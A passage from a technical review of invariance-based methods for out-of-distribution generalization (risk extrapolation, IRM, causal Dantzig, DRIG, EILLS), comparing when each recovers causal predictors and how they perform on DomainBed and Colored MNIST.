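Intervening on the direct effects of Y is enough to identify the causal predictor, even if those effects have effects of their own. Suppose Y influences X₂ and X₂ influences X₃. When X₂ is varied, some predictors that use the difference X₃ − X₂ still have equal risks across environments. This difference is pure noise, so choosing the equal-risk predictor with the lowest risk removes it.

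Equal risks can fail to identify the causal predictor when interventions are correlated. Suppose a change in lighting adds the same random amount to the equations for X₁ and X₂. Both inputs vary, but the predictor (1/3, 1/3) has a risk of 0.67 at every strength of the disturbance, because the disturbance's effects through the two inputs cancel. That risk is lower than the causal predictor's, so training would choose (1/3, 1/3) instead.

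Hidden common causes are also a problem if an input doesn't vary between environments. In the example with H, if N_X had the same variance in both environments, every b would have equal risks, and training would choose b = 2 at v = 1. A developer who suspects hidden common causes should therefore aim for strict domination across all inputs, but one who can rule them out may concentrate on inputs that Y could influence directly. Identifying those inputs requires some knowledge of the causal order, because the effects of Y are not labeled in the data.

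The guarantees for partial interventions are also much weaker. The sampling error in the bound shrinks only like n^(−1/8), so halving it takes 256 times as much data. The bound on the number of iterations needed for an error of ε grows like ε^(−20). Wang and colleagues say that it may be possible to improve both rates.

### Matching gradients instead of risks

Causal Dantzig, an earlier method for additive interventions, compares gradients rather than risks. In the linear model, the causal predictor's error has the same covariance with each input in every environment, or in symbols

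E_e[X(Y − β*ᵀX)] = E_f[X(Y − β*ᵀX)].

With two environments, this is a system of p linear equations in the p coefficients. It has a unique solution if the difference between the input matrices E_e[XXᵀ] and E_f[XXᵀ] is non-singular (has no zero eigenvalues). Hidden common causes do not change the solution, because they add the same amount to both sides.

For two environments and equal risk alone, this requirement is weaker than that of Wang and colleagues, although they describe it as stronger. Strict domination means that all eigenvalues of the difference have the same sign, while causal Dantzig also allows mixed signs. The table compares the methods in the three-variable model with v_Y = 1, with predictors written as (a, b).

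| (v₁, v₂) in the two environments | Predictors with equal risks | Lowest-risk choice among them | Causal Dantzig |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 1) and (4, 4) | (1, 0) only | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (1, 1) and (1, 4) | b = 0, any a | (1, 0) | no unique solution |
| (1, 1) and (4, 1) | a + b = 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | no unique solution |
| (1, 3) and (3, 1) | a = 1 or a + 2b = 1 | (1, 0.2) or (0.6, 0.2) | (1, 0) |

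The second row supports the claim of Wang and colleagues that NegDRO can succeed where causal Dantzig fails. The last row shows the reverse.

With more than two environments, a developer can require equal gradients across all of them. In this model, predictors with equal gradients also have equal risks, so requiring equal gradients never leaves more candidates than requiring equal risks. In the example with diag(1, 0, 0), diag(0, 1, 0) and diag(0, 0, 1), it leaves only the causal predictor. If several candidates remain, the developer can again take the one with the lowest risk. With exact risks and gradients, this procedure recovers β* whenever NegDRO does in the limit of large α. But matching risks needs only one number per environment and works with any network, whereas these gradient equations are specific to linear models.

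The gradients also provide a check on a linear NegDRO solution. If the covariance between the solution's error and some input differs clearly between environments, the solution isn't causal or the model doesn't hold. X₁ + 0.2X₂ + 0.2X₃ fails the check because the covariance with X₃ is −0.2 in two environments and −0.4 in the third. The check misses the mistake in the third row of the table, because every predictor with a + b = 1 passes.

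DRIG also recovers the causal coefficients as its strength γ goes to infinity. In that limit it minimizes

Σ_e ω_e(R_e − R₀) = uᵀ(Σ_e ω_eΔ_e − Δ₀)u,

which has its only minimum at u = 0 if the weighted average of the interventions strictly dominates the intervention in the reference environment. This is the same kind of condition as for NegDRO, but the developer has to name the reference environment and the weights in advance. In return, the problem is convex.

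### Why the methods differ on finite samples

Wang and colleagues compared the three methods on a model with four inputs, of which one is a direct cause of Y and one is a direct effect. They drew 10,000 examples from each of two environments. The second environment added noise of variance 2 to the effect of Y. It added either no noise or noise of variance 0.01 or 0.25 to each of the other three inputs.

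NegDRO came close to the causal coefficients in all three cases as α grew. Causal Dantzig and DRIG came close only in the case with the strongest noise. In the other two cases, the DRIG coefficients moved away from the causal ones as γ increased.

Causal Dantzig fails because it relies on a matrix that is singular or nearly singular. With 10,000 examples, the sampling error in the difference between two variances near 1 is about 0.02, which hides an added variance of 0.01. DRIG's failure is more surprising because the second environment in this experiment is at least as noisy as the first in every direction, which makes MM-REx and DRIG the same method when the risks are exact. Their different results must therefore come from sampling error or the optimization.

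Sampling error is the more likely explanation. The true difference R₂ − R₁ is never negative here, but its estimate can be negative for some predictors. DRIG multiplies that estimate by γ, so it rewards those predictors more strongly as γ grows. NegDRO penalizes a gap in either direction, so it does not reward a negative estimate. This is a practical advantage of MM-REx that does not show up when comparing the identification conditions alone.

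### Searching over subsets of inputs

Another approach is to look for a set of inputs whose relationship with Y is the same in every environment. Invariant causal prediction (ICP) fits a regression on every subset of the inputs and tests whether it is stable across environments. Environment invariant linear least squares (EILLS) adds a penalty to the summed risks. The penalty is zero only if, in every environment, the predictor's error is uncorrelated with each input it uses. Minimizing this penalized sum exactly also requires going through every subset, about a million for 20 inputs and 34 million for 25.

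EILLS identifies the causes only if every subset that contains a non-cause gives an unstable regression. Wang and colleagues object that an experimenter can't tell from this condition which interventions to perform. Both methods also assume that Y and its causes share no hidden causes. In the example with H, the regression coefficient on X changes from 2 to 1.4, so a stability test would reject X even though it is the true cause.

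When the assumptions hold, EILLS can be very accurate. Wang and colleagues repeated their larger simulation with 5,000 examples per environment, 5 to 120 inputs, no interventions on the unrelated inputs, and α set to 20 for NegDRO. EILLS had the lowest error up to 20 inputs but reached the 30-minute time limit from 25 inputs on. ICP estimated the coefficients poorly and reached the limit at 20 inputs. Causal Dantzig and DRIG did well with five inputs but not with more, because the additional inputs never varied. Only NegDRO stayed close to the causal coefficients throughout. Causal Dantzig, DRIG and ICP had an advantage in this comparison, because any settings they had were chosen to bring their estimates as close as possible to the true coefficients.

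Subset search requires so much computation in these two algorithms partly because the problem itself is hard. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) shows that it is computationally hard even with two environments. NegDRO avoids this difficulty by assuming more about how the environments differ, and its guarantee does not cover cases where those assumptions fail.

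The table summarizes what each method needs to identify the causal coefficients.

| Method | What the environments must provide | Hidden common causes of X and Y | Computation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NegDRO, equal risks alone | one weighted average of interventions strictly dominates another | allowed | gradient descent |
| NegDRO, lowest equal risk | strict domination only for the direct effects of Y, with separate interventions | not allowed | gradient descent, with weaker guarantees |
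| Causal Dantzig | two environments whose input matrices have a non-singular difference | allowed | linear equations |
| DRIG, γ → ∞ | a known reference environment that a weighted average of the others strictly dominates | allowed | convex minimization |
| EILLS | an unstable regression for every subset with a non-cause | not allowed | search over subsets |

Except for the theorem that requires every possible intervention, these results all concern linear models. *Causality Pursuit from Heterogeneous Environments via Neural Adversarial Invariance Learning* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2024) extends the search for stable sets to nonlinear regression. It assumes that the mean of Y given an unknown set of inputs is the same in every environment, a condition on the conditional mean rather than on the risk. For deep networks trained with MM-REx or V-REx, no comparable condition guarantees that equal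 training risks lead to the causal predictor.

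## Recognising when equal risk is the wrong target

MM-REx and V-REx make the training risks more equal even when the conditions for recovering the causal predictor fail. Nearly equal risks are therefore weak evidence that a predictor is causal, and the developer has to look for other signs.

### When some environments have noisier targets

Suppose that in the three-variable model v_Y is 1 in one training environment and 2 in the other, while v₁ = v₂ = 1 in both. The risk of aX₁ + bX₂ is then

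R(a, b) = (1 − a − b)² + (1 − b)²v_Y + b².

Only the middle term differs between the environments, so equal risk requires b = 1. The risk is then a² + 1, which is lowest at a = 0. In the limit of large α, MM-REx therefore uses only X₂, the effect of Y, and ignores the cause. This predictor has a risk of 1 in both environments, compared with 1 and 2 for the causal predictor, so we can't detect the problem from the training risks. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* derives the same result for links of any strength between the variables.

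At finite α, the worst-case environment has v_Y = 2 + α, and the best weight on X₂ is (2 + α)/(3 + α). The table lists risks in the two training environments and in two new ones. ERM uses equal amounts of data from each training environment.

| Method | Weight on X₂ | v_Y = 1 | v_Y = 2 | New: v_Y = 12 | New: v_Y = 1, v₂ = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ERM | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 2.28 | 3.76 |
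| Group DRO | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 1.78 | 4.56 |
| MM-REx, α = 10 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 8.53 |
| MM-REx, α → ∞ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Causal predictor | 0 | 1 | 2 | 12 | 1 |

MM-REx protects against the change that occurred in training. A developer who expects Y to become much noisier should use X₂. But if X₂ itself may become noisier, raising α worsens performance, and even group DRO does worse than ERM.

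IRM avoids this failure because it doesn't compare risks. For squared error, the IRMv1 penalty is zero when the predictor's error is uncorrelated with its prediction in every environment. Here that means

(a + b)(1 − a − b) + b(1 − b)v_Y − b² = 0

at both values of v_Y. Only the causal predictor and the zero predictor satisfy both equations, and the causal predictor has the lower risk. Causal Dantzig would not help, because its equations also require b = 1.

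Krueger and colleagues ran linear simulations designed by Arjovsky and colleagues, in which the inputs include causes and effects of Y. The table lists the mean squared error of the estimated weights over seven runs. For the last column, they subtracted the variance of Y from each environment's risk.

| Noise that varies | Weights on | IRM | REx | REx minus Var(Y) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
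| in the effects | causes | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.82 |
| in the effects | effects | 0.001 | 0.008 | 1.42 |
| in Y | causes | 0.005 | 0.039 | 0.77 |
| in Y | effects | 0.10 | 19.15 | 1.04 |

REx did about as well as IRM when Y was equally noisy in every environment, including in simulations with hidden common causes. It did much worse when the noise in Y varied. When each input was a mixture of causes and effects, the error in the causal weights was 0.04 for IRM and 7.76 for REx. The simulations don't exactly match the two-input calculation, in which the weights on the causes should go to zero. REx estimated those weights fairly well but got the weights on the effects wrong.

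A developer who believes certain inputs cause Y can check for unequal noise by regressing Y on them separately in each environment. In the example, regressing on X₁ gives a slope of 1 in both environments but residual variances of 1 and 2. When the slopes are similar but the residual variances differ, comparing raw risks can be misleading.

### Subtracting a baseline or comparing regrets

One remedy is to subtract a baseline r_e from each environment's risk before comparing the risks. In the example, the right baseline is v_Y. The difference R_e − v_Y is equal in both environments if (1 − b)² = 1, and the solution with the lowest risk is b = 0 and a = 1, which is the causal predictor.

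The baseline has to be fairly accurate. If the developer estimates the difference between the two noise variances as δ when it is actually 1, the weight on X₂ is b = 1 − √δ, so an estimate of 0.8 leaves a weight of 0.11. If the noise is mostly labelling error, the developer can estimate it by having people label some examples twice. Otherwise, estimating it usually requires the causal predictor that training is meant to find.

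The variance of Y is easy to measure, but Krueger and colleagues found that it did not work as a baseline and hurt REx in simulations where REx had previously worked, probably because it includes the part of Y that its causes explain. In Arjovsky and colleagues' version of the three-variable model, v₁ and v_Y both rise from 10 to 20. The causal predictor's risk rises by 10 between the environments, but the variance of Y rises by 20, so the predictor's corrected risk is unequal. The best predictors that pass the corrected test ignore X₂ and give X₁ a weight of 0 or 2, and neither does better than always predicting zero.

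Comparing regrets means subtracting the lowest achievable risk in each environment from the predictor's risk there. In the example, these lowest risks are 0.5 and 0.67, and equal regret gives the predictor 0.41X₁ + 0.59X₂, which is almost the same as ERM's. Equalising regret keeps the predictor from moving towards X₂ alone, but it doesn't lead to the causal predictor, because the best predictor in each environment also uses X₂. Regret is more suitable when environments differ in difficulty and the developer isn't worried about misleading features. It requires an extra model for each environment, and the lowest achievable risk is hard to estimate in an environment with little data.

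### Levelling down

A model's risks can also be equal because it performs badly in every environment. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that REx cannot distinguish underfitting from noise in the data, and so may force predictions to be equally bad in all environments.

In the earlier example with three environments, predictor B had error rates of 0.44, 0.45 and 0.45, and a coin toss had 0.50 in each. The coin toss has a lower MM-REx objective than B once α exceeds 5, and a lower V-REx objective once β exceeds about 7,200. Krueger and colleagues tried much larger values of β on Colored MNIST, although they trained on cross-entropy rather than the error rate.

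To detect this, the developer can compare each training risk with that of a predictor that ignores the inputs. With two classes, a predictor that always gives each class a probability of 50% has a cross-entropy of ln 2, about 0.69, whatever the class proportions. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) reports a probable example of this collapse, for IRM rather than REx. On three classification tasks, one way of training IRMv1 gave a risk of 0.69 on both training and test data, while reference predictors reached 0.47, 0.57 and 0.22 in training. A different way of training IRMv1 gave training risks of 0.40, 0.62 and 0.17, so the training procedure contributed to the collapse. Regression with squared error is less exposed, because a constant prediction has equal risks only if Y's mean squared distance from that constant is the same in every environment.

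A rise in every training risk isn't enough to diagnose levelling down, because every training risk also rises when a model switches from colour to shape on Colored MNIST. The shape model still predicts far better than guessing, unlike a collapsed model.

On Colored MNIST, some models overshoot and learn a rule such as "not colour". In their random search, Krueger and colleagues treated test accuracy above training accuracy as a sign of this. REx produced such models more often than IRM when the covariate shift was mild.

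Ignoring the inputs can also be the right response to a large shift. Krueger and colleagues describe a model that can't tell serious cases from minor ones and must guess. Suppose that missing a serious case gives a loss of 3, a false alarm gives a loss of 1, and serious cases make up 10% and 20% of two equally large training environments. ERM and group DRO never guess "serious", which gives risks of 0.3 and 0.6. MM-REx with any α above 0.5 guesses "serious" 75% of the time, which gives a risk of 0.75 for any share of serious cases. This risk is higher than that of ERM and group DRO in both training environments but lower wherever serious cases exceed 25%. The developer has to judge whether such environments are likely.

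### Too few environments for the unstable features

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, ask how many environments IRM needs. In their setup, a label y of +1 or −1 generates two groups of normally distributed features. The stable features have mean yμ_c and variance σ_c² in every environment. The d unstable features have mean yμ_e and variance σ_e², which may both differ between environments. The predictor receives some function of all these features as its input.

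They prove that when that function is linear and there are more than d environments, IRM finds the best predictor based on stable features, under mild conditions. With d or fewer environments whose means are linearly independent, some predictor that uses unstable features satisfies IRM's constraint and has a lower risk.

For example, suppose all variances are 1, the classes are equally common, and one stable feature has mean y. Two unstable features, such as the greenness and brightness of the background, have means (2y, y) in one training environment and (y, 2y) in the other. Their sum has mean 3y in both, so its link with the label is the same throughout training. Predicting from the sum gives an error rate of 1.7% in each environment, compared with 15.9% for the stable feature. If a new environment reverses the links, the error rate rises to 98.3%. A third training environment would reveal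 the problem only if the means of the two unstable features there did not add up to 3y.

Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that if σ_e is the same in every environment, some predictor using unstable features has a lower V-REx objective than the best stable predictor at every β. It also has a lower MM-REx objective at every α, because each predictor has the same risk in all training environments and so incurs no penalty. When the variances differ, a predictor that uses only unstable features can still have equal error rates across environments, and it outperforms the stable one if those features are informative enough. In simulations with unit variances, this remained possible until the number of environments was roughly the number of unstable features minus the number of stable ones. With 100 unstable and 10 stable features, that would be about 90 environments.

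Their proof that more than d environments suffice covers only IRM. The same number suffices for REx in the special case where the predictor is linear, the classes are equally common, the variances are equal, the risk is the error rate, and the means are in general position. Equal error rates then require the unstable part of the score to have the same mean in every environment. With d + 1 such environments, this is possible only if the weights in the unstable part are all zero.

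This is consistent with the theorem of Wang and colleagues, in which two environments can suffice for any number of inputs. Their theorem assumes that the effect of Y on each input stays fixed while the added noise changes. Here the effect itself changes, and each environment reveals only one direction of that change.

### Predictors that ignore unstable features only near the training data

With a non-linear model, even many environments may not be enough. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that checks whether the unstable features lie close to their mean for either label in any training environment. If they do, it uses only the stable features. Otherwise, it uses the predictor that ERM would learn from all the features.

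In high dimensions, almost all the training data pass this check. For a radius of √(εd) and unit variances, the share p that fails is at most

exp(−d · min(ε − 1, (ε − 1)²)/8), for ε > 1.

With d = 100 and ε = 2, the share p is about four in a million. Error rates can differ between environments by at most p, so their variance is at most p²/4. Even with β = 1,000,000, the V-REx penalty would be at most 0.0000035. The same construction makes the IRMv1 penalty tiny, so the result applies to both methods.

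In a new environment whose mean is far enough from all the training means, nearly every example fails the check, and the predictor behaves like ERM. If the new environment also reverses the link between the unstable features and the label strongly enough, the predictor's error rate approaches or exceeds 97.5%.

Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that IRM and its alternatives do not fundamentally improve on ERM in this setting. They prove that a predictor can have a small penalty and still predict badly far from the training data. Such a predictor would have to distinguish inputs near the training data from inputs far away, and the proof doesn't show that gradient descent would find it. Held-out examples from the training environments would not expose the problem, so the developer needs to test on an environment far from the training ones.

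### Failures of IRM that do not carry over

Some known problems with IRM are specific to its constraint. In an example from Kamath and colleagues with one stable and one unstable input, the rescaling version of IRM does worse than ERM. It selects a predictor with training risks of 0.15 and 0.17, which a strong enough penalty on unequal risks would rule out.

REx finds the stable predictor in this case. The risk of any fixed predictor is linear in how often the unstable input disagrees with the label, so a predictor with equal risks at the training rates of 20% and 25% has that same risk at 50%, where the unstable input carries no information. No predictor has lower risk at 50% than the stable one, whose risk is 0.18, so the stable predictor has the lowest risk of all predictors with equal risks. MM-REx reaches it at α = 5, when the extrapolated set extends to 50% disagreement. *Pareto Invariant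 Risk Minimization* (2022) analyses the same case by combining the equal-risk requirement with the condition behind IRMv1.

Full IRM can fail too. In Kamath and colleagues' example, the best predictor from X₁ has a risk of 0.47 in every environment, while the best predictor from X₂ has a risk of 0.47 + 0.09θ. Both satisfy IRM's constraint. If θ is negative in all training environments, IRM selects the X₂ predictor, although its risk is higher than the X₁ predictor's wherever θ is positive. In this case, a strong penalty on unequal risks favours the X₁ predictor.

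Kamath and colleagues prove that if the environments depend continuously on a parameter, with no further restriction, even infinitely many training environments may not be enough to identify which relationships stay invariant at other parameter values. Equal risk has the same limitation, since a predictor's risk can be constant over the training range and change beyond it.

### How α magnifies sampling error

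Suppose there are two environments and the second has the larger risk, so that R_MM = (1 + α)R₂ − αR₁. Let s₁ and s₂ be the standard deviations of the loss on single examples, and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of examples. For a fixed predictor, the standard error of the estimated objective is

√((1 + α)²s₂²/n₂ + α²s₁²/n₁).

The table applies this to a predictor with an error rate of 25% in both environments, where s₁ = s₂ = 0.43.

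| α | Standard error with 1,000 examples per environment | Examples per environment needed for a standard error of 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.014 | 1,875 |
| 1 | 0.031 | 9,375 |
| 5 | 0.107 | 114,375 |
| 10 | 0.204 | 414,375 |

Sampling error also biases the objective upwards. Even if the true risks are equal, the estimated risks differ, and MM-REx multiplies the gap between them by α + ½. With 1,000 examples per environment, the estimated gap averages about 0.015. For a predictor with a true risk of 0.25 in both environments, this raises the objective at α = 10 from 0.25 to 0.41 on average.

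Random guessing has no such bias, because its expected error is 0.5 on every example. Sampling error therefore makes levelling down more likely. On average, guessing beats the 25% predictor once α exceeds about 4.6 with 100 examples per environment, or about 15.7 with 1,000.

Kamath and colleagues show that slight sampling error can make the rescaling version of IRM return the zero predictor. They start with three environments in which the first input disagrees with the label 25% of the time and the second disagrees 10%, 20% and 30% of the time, respectively. To imitate the sampling error that produces this result, they change the first input's rates to 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1%, and the second's to 10.5%, 19.5% and 30.2%.

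The same thing happens to MM-REx. With the original rates, α = 2/3 is enough for it to drop the second input and keep the first. With the altered rates, no predictor with equal risks beats the zero predictor on squared error, and MM-REx returns the zero predictor for any α above about 19. A moderate α would avoid this and still remove most of the reliance on the second input.

Before raising α, the developer should compare the gap between held-out risks with its standard error, √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂). In the example with 1,000 data points per environment, the standard error is 0.019, so a gap below about 0.04 could easily be noise. Raising α to close such a gap mostly fits the model to the sample. Collecting more data from the smallest environment will usually help more.

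### Making environments from a single dataset

With only one environment, its weight must be 1, so both versions of REx reduce to ERM. Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments*, instead create environments by reweighting one dataset. They assume that

Y = g₀(X) + ε,

where g₀ is the causal predictor and the noise ε has mean zero and is independent of g₀(X). The inputs may still include effects of Y.

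Under this assumption, the causal predictor's mean squared error is the same at every predicted value, so giving more weight to examples with high or low predictions doesn't change its risk. The developer can test any other predictor g the same way, by reweighting the data according to g(X). Environments that keep only the examples with predictions up to some threshold t are enough for this test.

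Let L be the squared error of g on an example. The Cramér–von Mises penalty, which takes its name from a standard distance between distributions, averages the squared violations over all thresholds:

T(g) = ∫ (E[L · 1{g(X) ≤ t}] − E[L] · P(g(X) ≤ t))² dP_g(t).

Here 1{g(X) ≤ t} is 1 if the prediction is at most t and 0 otherwise, and P_g is the distribution of the predictions. For example, if the mean squared error is 1 for the lower half of the predictions and 3 for the upper half, T is 1/12. T is zero exactly when the error is the same at almost every predicted value. Training minimizes E[L] + λT(g).

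This objective is also a worst-case risk over reweightings by predicted value, minus a penalty for strong reweighting. The penalty shrinks as λ grows. As with MM-REx, some of these reweightings are signed measures. In the example with T = 1/12, the worst case is guaranteed to be a real distribution for λ up to 0.87. Above that, the objective may be only an upper bound for real distributions. All the reweighted environments have the same P(Y|X), so at finite λ this guarantee doesn't cover a change in how Y influences its effects.

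Protecting against such changes requires recovering g₀, and for that Yang and colleagues need an orthogonality condition, that every predictor g with T(g) = 0 satisfies E[g(X)ε] = 0. Such a predictor's risk is then the noise variance plus E[(g(X) − g₀(X))²], which is lowest at g = g₀. One dataset isn't enough to tell whether the condition holds. Yang and colleagues also provide a test of whether T(g) = 0, but a predictor that passes it isn't necessarily causal.

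The condition fails if X and Y are jointly normal and least squares differs from the causal predictor. In that case the least-squares error is independent of X, so least squares has zero penalty. No predictor has a lower risk, so the method returns least squares at every λ. In the three-variable model with normal noise and all variances equal to 1, it would give 0.5X₁ + 0.5X₂.

Yang and colleagues therefore used noise with two peaks in a linear simulation with one cause and one effect of Y. Least squares had a mean squared error of 2.86 without a shift and between 8.93 and 13.86 when they changed how the effect arose. With λ = 1,000,000, their method's error stayed between 4.01 and 4.03 with or without a shift, which is almost exactly the error of the causal predictor.

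In a non-linear simulation with 2,000 training examples, a neural network's distance from g₀ was 0.70 with ERM and 0.41 with λ = 100, but rose to 0.80 with λ = 10,000. Yang and colleagues suggest that at large λ, training may favour functions whose penalty is small only in the sample. They have no rule for choosing λ from the data.

With several observed environments, the penalty is computed within each one and averaged. The error must be constant across predictions within an environment, but its level may differ between environments. This version can therefore handle unequal noise in Y. In the example with v_Y = 1 and v_Y = 2, if all noise is normal, a non-constant linear predictor has zero penalty only if its error is uncorrelated with its prediction in both environments. IRMv1 has the same condition, and only the causal predictor meets it.

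Yang and colleagues also used the gene data and 50 test perturbations on which Shen and colleagues had tested DRIG. They varied the number of perturbed training environments and averaged over 20 random selections. The table lists the largest mean squared error over the test environments.

| Perturbed environments in training | Pooled least squares | DRIG | Cramér–von Mises penalty | DRIG with the penalty |
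| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.113 | – | 0.741 | – |
| 1 | 1.113 | 0.993 | 0.731 | 0.721 |
| 3 | 1.033 | 0.776 | 0.730 | 0.678 |
| 5 | 0.939 | 0.705 | 0.731 | 0.671 |
| 10 | 0.821 | 0.688 | 0.729 | 0.677 |

Without any perturbed cells, the penalty lowered the largest error by a third. Additional environments barely improved the penalty's result, while DRIG kept improving and overtook it at five. These results are optimistic, because Yang and colleagues chose each method's settings by its error on the test environments. Without perturbed cells, the best λ was always the largest they tried, so a developer with only one environment would not have known how strong to make the penalty.

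## Comparing the methods on unseen environments

Several accuracies in the earlier sections came from models that researchers had tuned on the test environment. A developer choosing between group DRO and REx usually can't tune this way, because no data from the new environment exist yet. Published results for both methods depend heavily on how researchers chose the settings.

### How to run a fair comparison

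The developer should hold out whole environments, because fresh examples from the training environments only measure performance at the corners of the hull. At least one held-out environment should lie outside the hull. Group DRO already trains for the worst case inside it, so any advantage of negative weights should appear outside the hull.

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a test suite with seven image datasets. Each environment of a dataset is held out in turn, and the test accuracies are averaged. This average can hide how a method performs far outside the hull of the training environments. In the original version of Colored MNIST, for example, colour gives the wrong label for 10%, 20% and 90% of the pictures in the three environments. The 20% environment lies inside the hull of the other two, the 10% environment lies just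 outside (α = 1/7), and only the 90% environment lies far outside (α = 7).

Suppose a model relies on colour when it trains on the 10% and 20% environments, and on shape otherwise. Its accuracy is 10% in the hardest test and up to 75% in the other two, for an average of up to about 53%. That average is close to chance, although the model does well in two environments and is wrong 90% of the time in the third. A comparison should therefore report accuracy in the worst held-out environment as well as the average.

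Every method should also get the same tuning effort. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz gave each method 20 random settings per test environment, then repeated the whole search three times with new settings, starting parameters and data splits, so their error bars include variation from tuning. They trained 45,900 networks in total. Every method should also have the option of a warm-up with ERM, since Eastwood and colleagues found that it raised the accuracy of V-REx on Colored MNIST by 16 points.

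### The first experiments with REx

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* compared the methods on the hardest of these tests, training on the 10% and 20% environments and testing on the 90% one. Krueger and colleagues kept the settings of Arjovsky and colleagues and replaced only the penalty. The results depended on tuning on the test environment. The table lists accuracies in percent.

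| Method | Training | Test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| V-REx | 71.5 | 68.7 |
| IRM | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| MM-REx | 72.4 | 66.1 |
| Group DRO | 88.9 | 22.3 |
| ERM | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| Network trained on grey digits | 73.5 | 73.0 |

The differences among V-REx, IRM and MM-REx are small compared with the variation between runs, but the gap between these methods and group DRO is large, at more than 40 points. This gap is consistent with the earlier calculation that colour remains the better cue throughout the hull. It also depends on using the two sources as the groups, because group DRO does not rely on colour when label and colour define the groups.

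Krueger and colleagues then made three variants in which the training environments also differ in their inputs. The first changes the balance between the digits 0–4 and 5–9, the second changes which digits are common within each class, and the third uses two shades of each colour and changes how common each shade is. A number p sets the imbalance, from 0, where the environments share no inputs, to 0.5, where they are balanced. With the original settings, V-REx did better than IRM in all three variants.

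In their random search over settings, IRM never beat guessing at strong imbalance. V-REx beat guessing in 4.4% of settings for the class variant, 23.7% for the digit variant and 2.0% for the colour variant. Good settings for V-REx therefore exist, but a developer has to find them. The chance that 20 random settings include at least one that beats guessing is 59% for the class variant, over 99% for the digit variant and 33% for the colour variant. The developer would then have to recognise that setting without test data.

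### Control tasks with a misleading observation

Krueger and colleagues did not tune on the test task in their control experiments, which used simulated robots from the DeepMind Control Suite. The learning agent observed the robot's state with noise added, along with a noiseless copy of one or two state variables. The copy was multiplied by 1 in one training environment, 2 in the other and 3 in the test environment. The agent also learned to predict its next three rewards from its observations and planned actions. Within one environment, the noiseless copy predicts reward better than the noisy state, but its scale changes between environments.

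The penalty strength and the time to raise it were chosen on a third task, balancing a pole on a cart, and reused for a walking robot and a spinning finger. Over ten runs on each task, REx did better than IRM and ERM. The experiment did not include group DRO, so it shows a benefit over pooling the data but not whether that benefit comes from extrapolation or from worst-case training over the hull.

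The test environment is also outside the extrapolated set for any finite α, assuming a linear reward predictor and the same distribution of states and rewards in every environment. Matching the copy's covariance with reward in the test environment takes weights of −1 and 2 on the training environments. These weights make the copy's mean square 7 times that of the original variable, but in the test environment it is 9 times. REx presumably succeeded because equalizing the risks made the agent rely less on the copy, as happened with colour at values of α well below 7.

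Two other experiments found little difference between the methods. In one, Krueger and colleagues tuned the settings on VLCS, which combines four collections of photographs, and then tested on PACS without further changes. Average accuracy was 71.1% for REx, 70.9% for IRM and 70.6% for ERM. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that the quality of settings chosen this way is limited by how similar the two datasets are.

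The other experiment used 37 financial indicators to predict whether a company's value would rise in the following year. Each year from 2014 to 2018 was an environment. Each split used three years for training, one for deciding when to stop training and one for testing. Across the 20 possible splits, accuracy was 55.5% for REx, 55.3% for IRM and 54.6% for ERM, with error bars of about five points. Some splits trained on later years and tested on earlier ones, which a forecaster could not do.

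### DomainBed finds almost no difference

In DomainBed, the groups for group DRO are the source environments, so its results test the hull that a developer would get without recording any attributes. DomainBed's first release did not include V-REx, but Krueger and colleagues ran it on the four datasets that needed the least compute. The accuracies below come from models selected on held-out examples from the training environments. Office-Home contains pictures of everyday objects in four styles.

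| Method | Colored MNIST | VLCS | PACS | Office-Home |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ERM | 52.0 | 77.4 | 85.7 | 67.5 |
| IRM | 51.8 | 78.1 | 84.4 | 66.6 |
| Group DRO | 52.0 | 77.2 | 84.1 | 66.9 |
| V-REx | 52.1 | 77.9 | 85.8 | 66.7 |

The 52% on Colored MNIST is close to the 53% calculated above for a model that fails completely in the hardest test. The 52% is an average over three tests, so it can't be compared directly with the 68.7% from the earlier experiment.

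Over all seven datasets, ERM averaged 67.0% and group DRO 65.5%. Three quarters of that gap comes from DomainNet, where group DRO did worst relative to ERM (33.7% against 41.2%). This may be because some of DomainNet's environments are much harder than others and group DRO gave them most of the weight. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that no method beat ERM's average by more than one point under any selection rule. They attribute ERM's strong performance to a larger network, strong data augmentation and careful tuning, and say that other methods might benefit from the same treatment.

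### The dispute over model selection

The choice of selection rule had a large effect on Colored MNIST, as the DomainBed averages show.

| Data used to select the model | Assumption | ERM | Group DRO | IRM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Held-out examples from the training environments | test data resemble training data | 52.0 | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| Each training environment left out in turn | all environments come from one source of environments | 34.2 | 32.2 | 36.3 |
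| Test environment, one query for each of 20 settings | none, but needs test data | 58.5 | 61.2 | 70.2 |

IRM gains 18 points from access to the test environment, while ERM gains 6.5. This is probably because some IRM settings produce models that ignore colour, as the penalty was meant to do, but selection on training environments rejects them because models that use colour predict better there. The same applies to V-REx.

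Holding out a training environment for validation doesn't help choose settings in this dataset. One of the three environments is reserved for testing, so holding out another leaves each model only one to train on. With a single training environment, group DRO, V-REx and ERM are the same method, so the validation results carry no information about β. They may even favour bad settings. If colour mispredicts the label 10% of the time in the training environment and the validation environment reverses the link, a model that has learned almost nothing scores higher than one that has learned to use colour. A useful comparison of this kind needs at least three training environments, so that two remain when one is held out.

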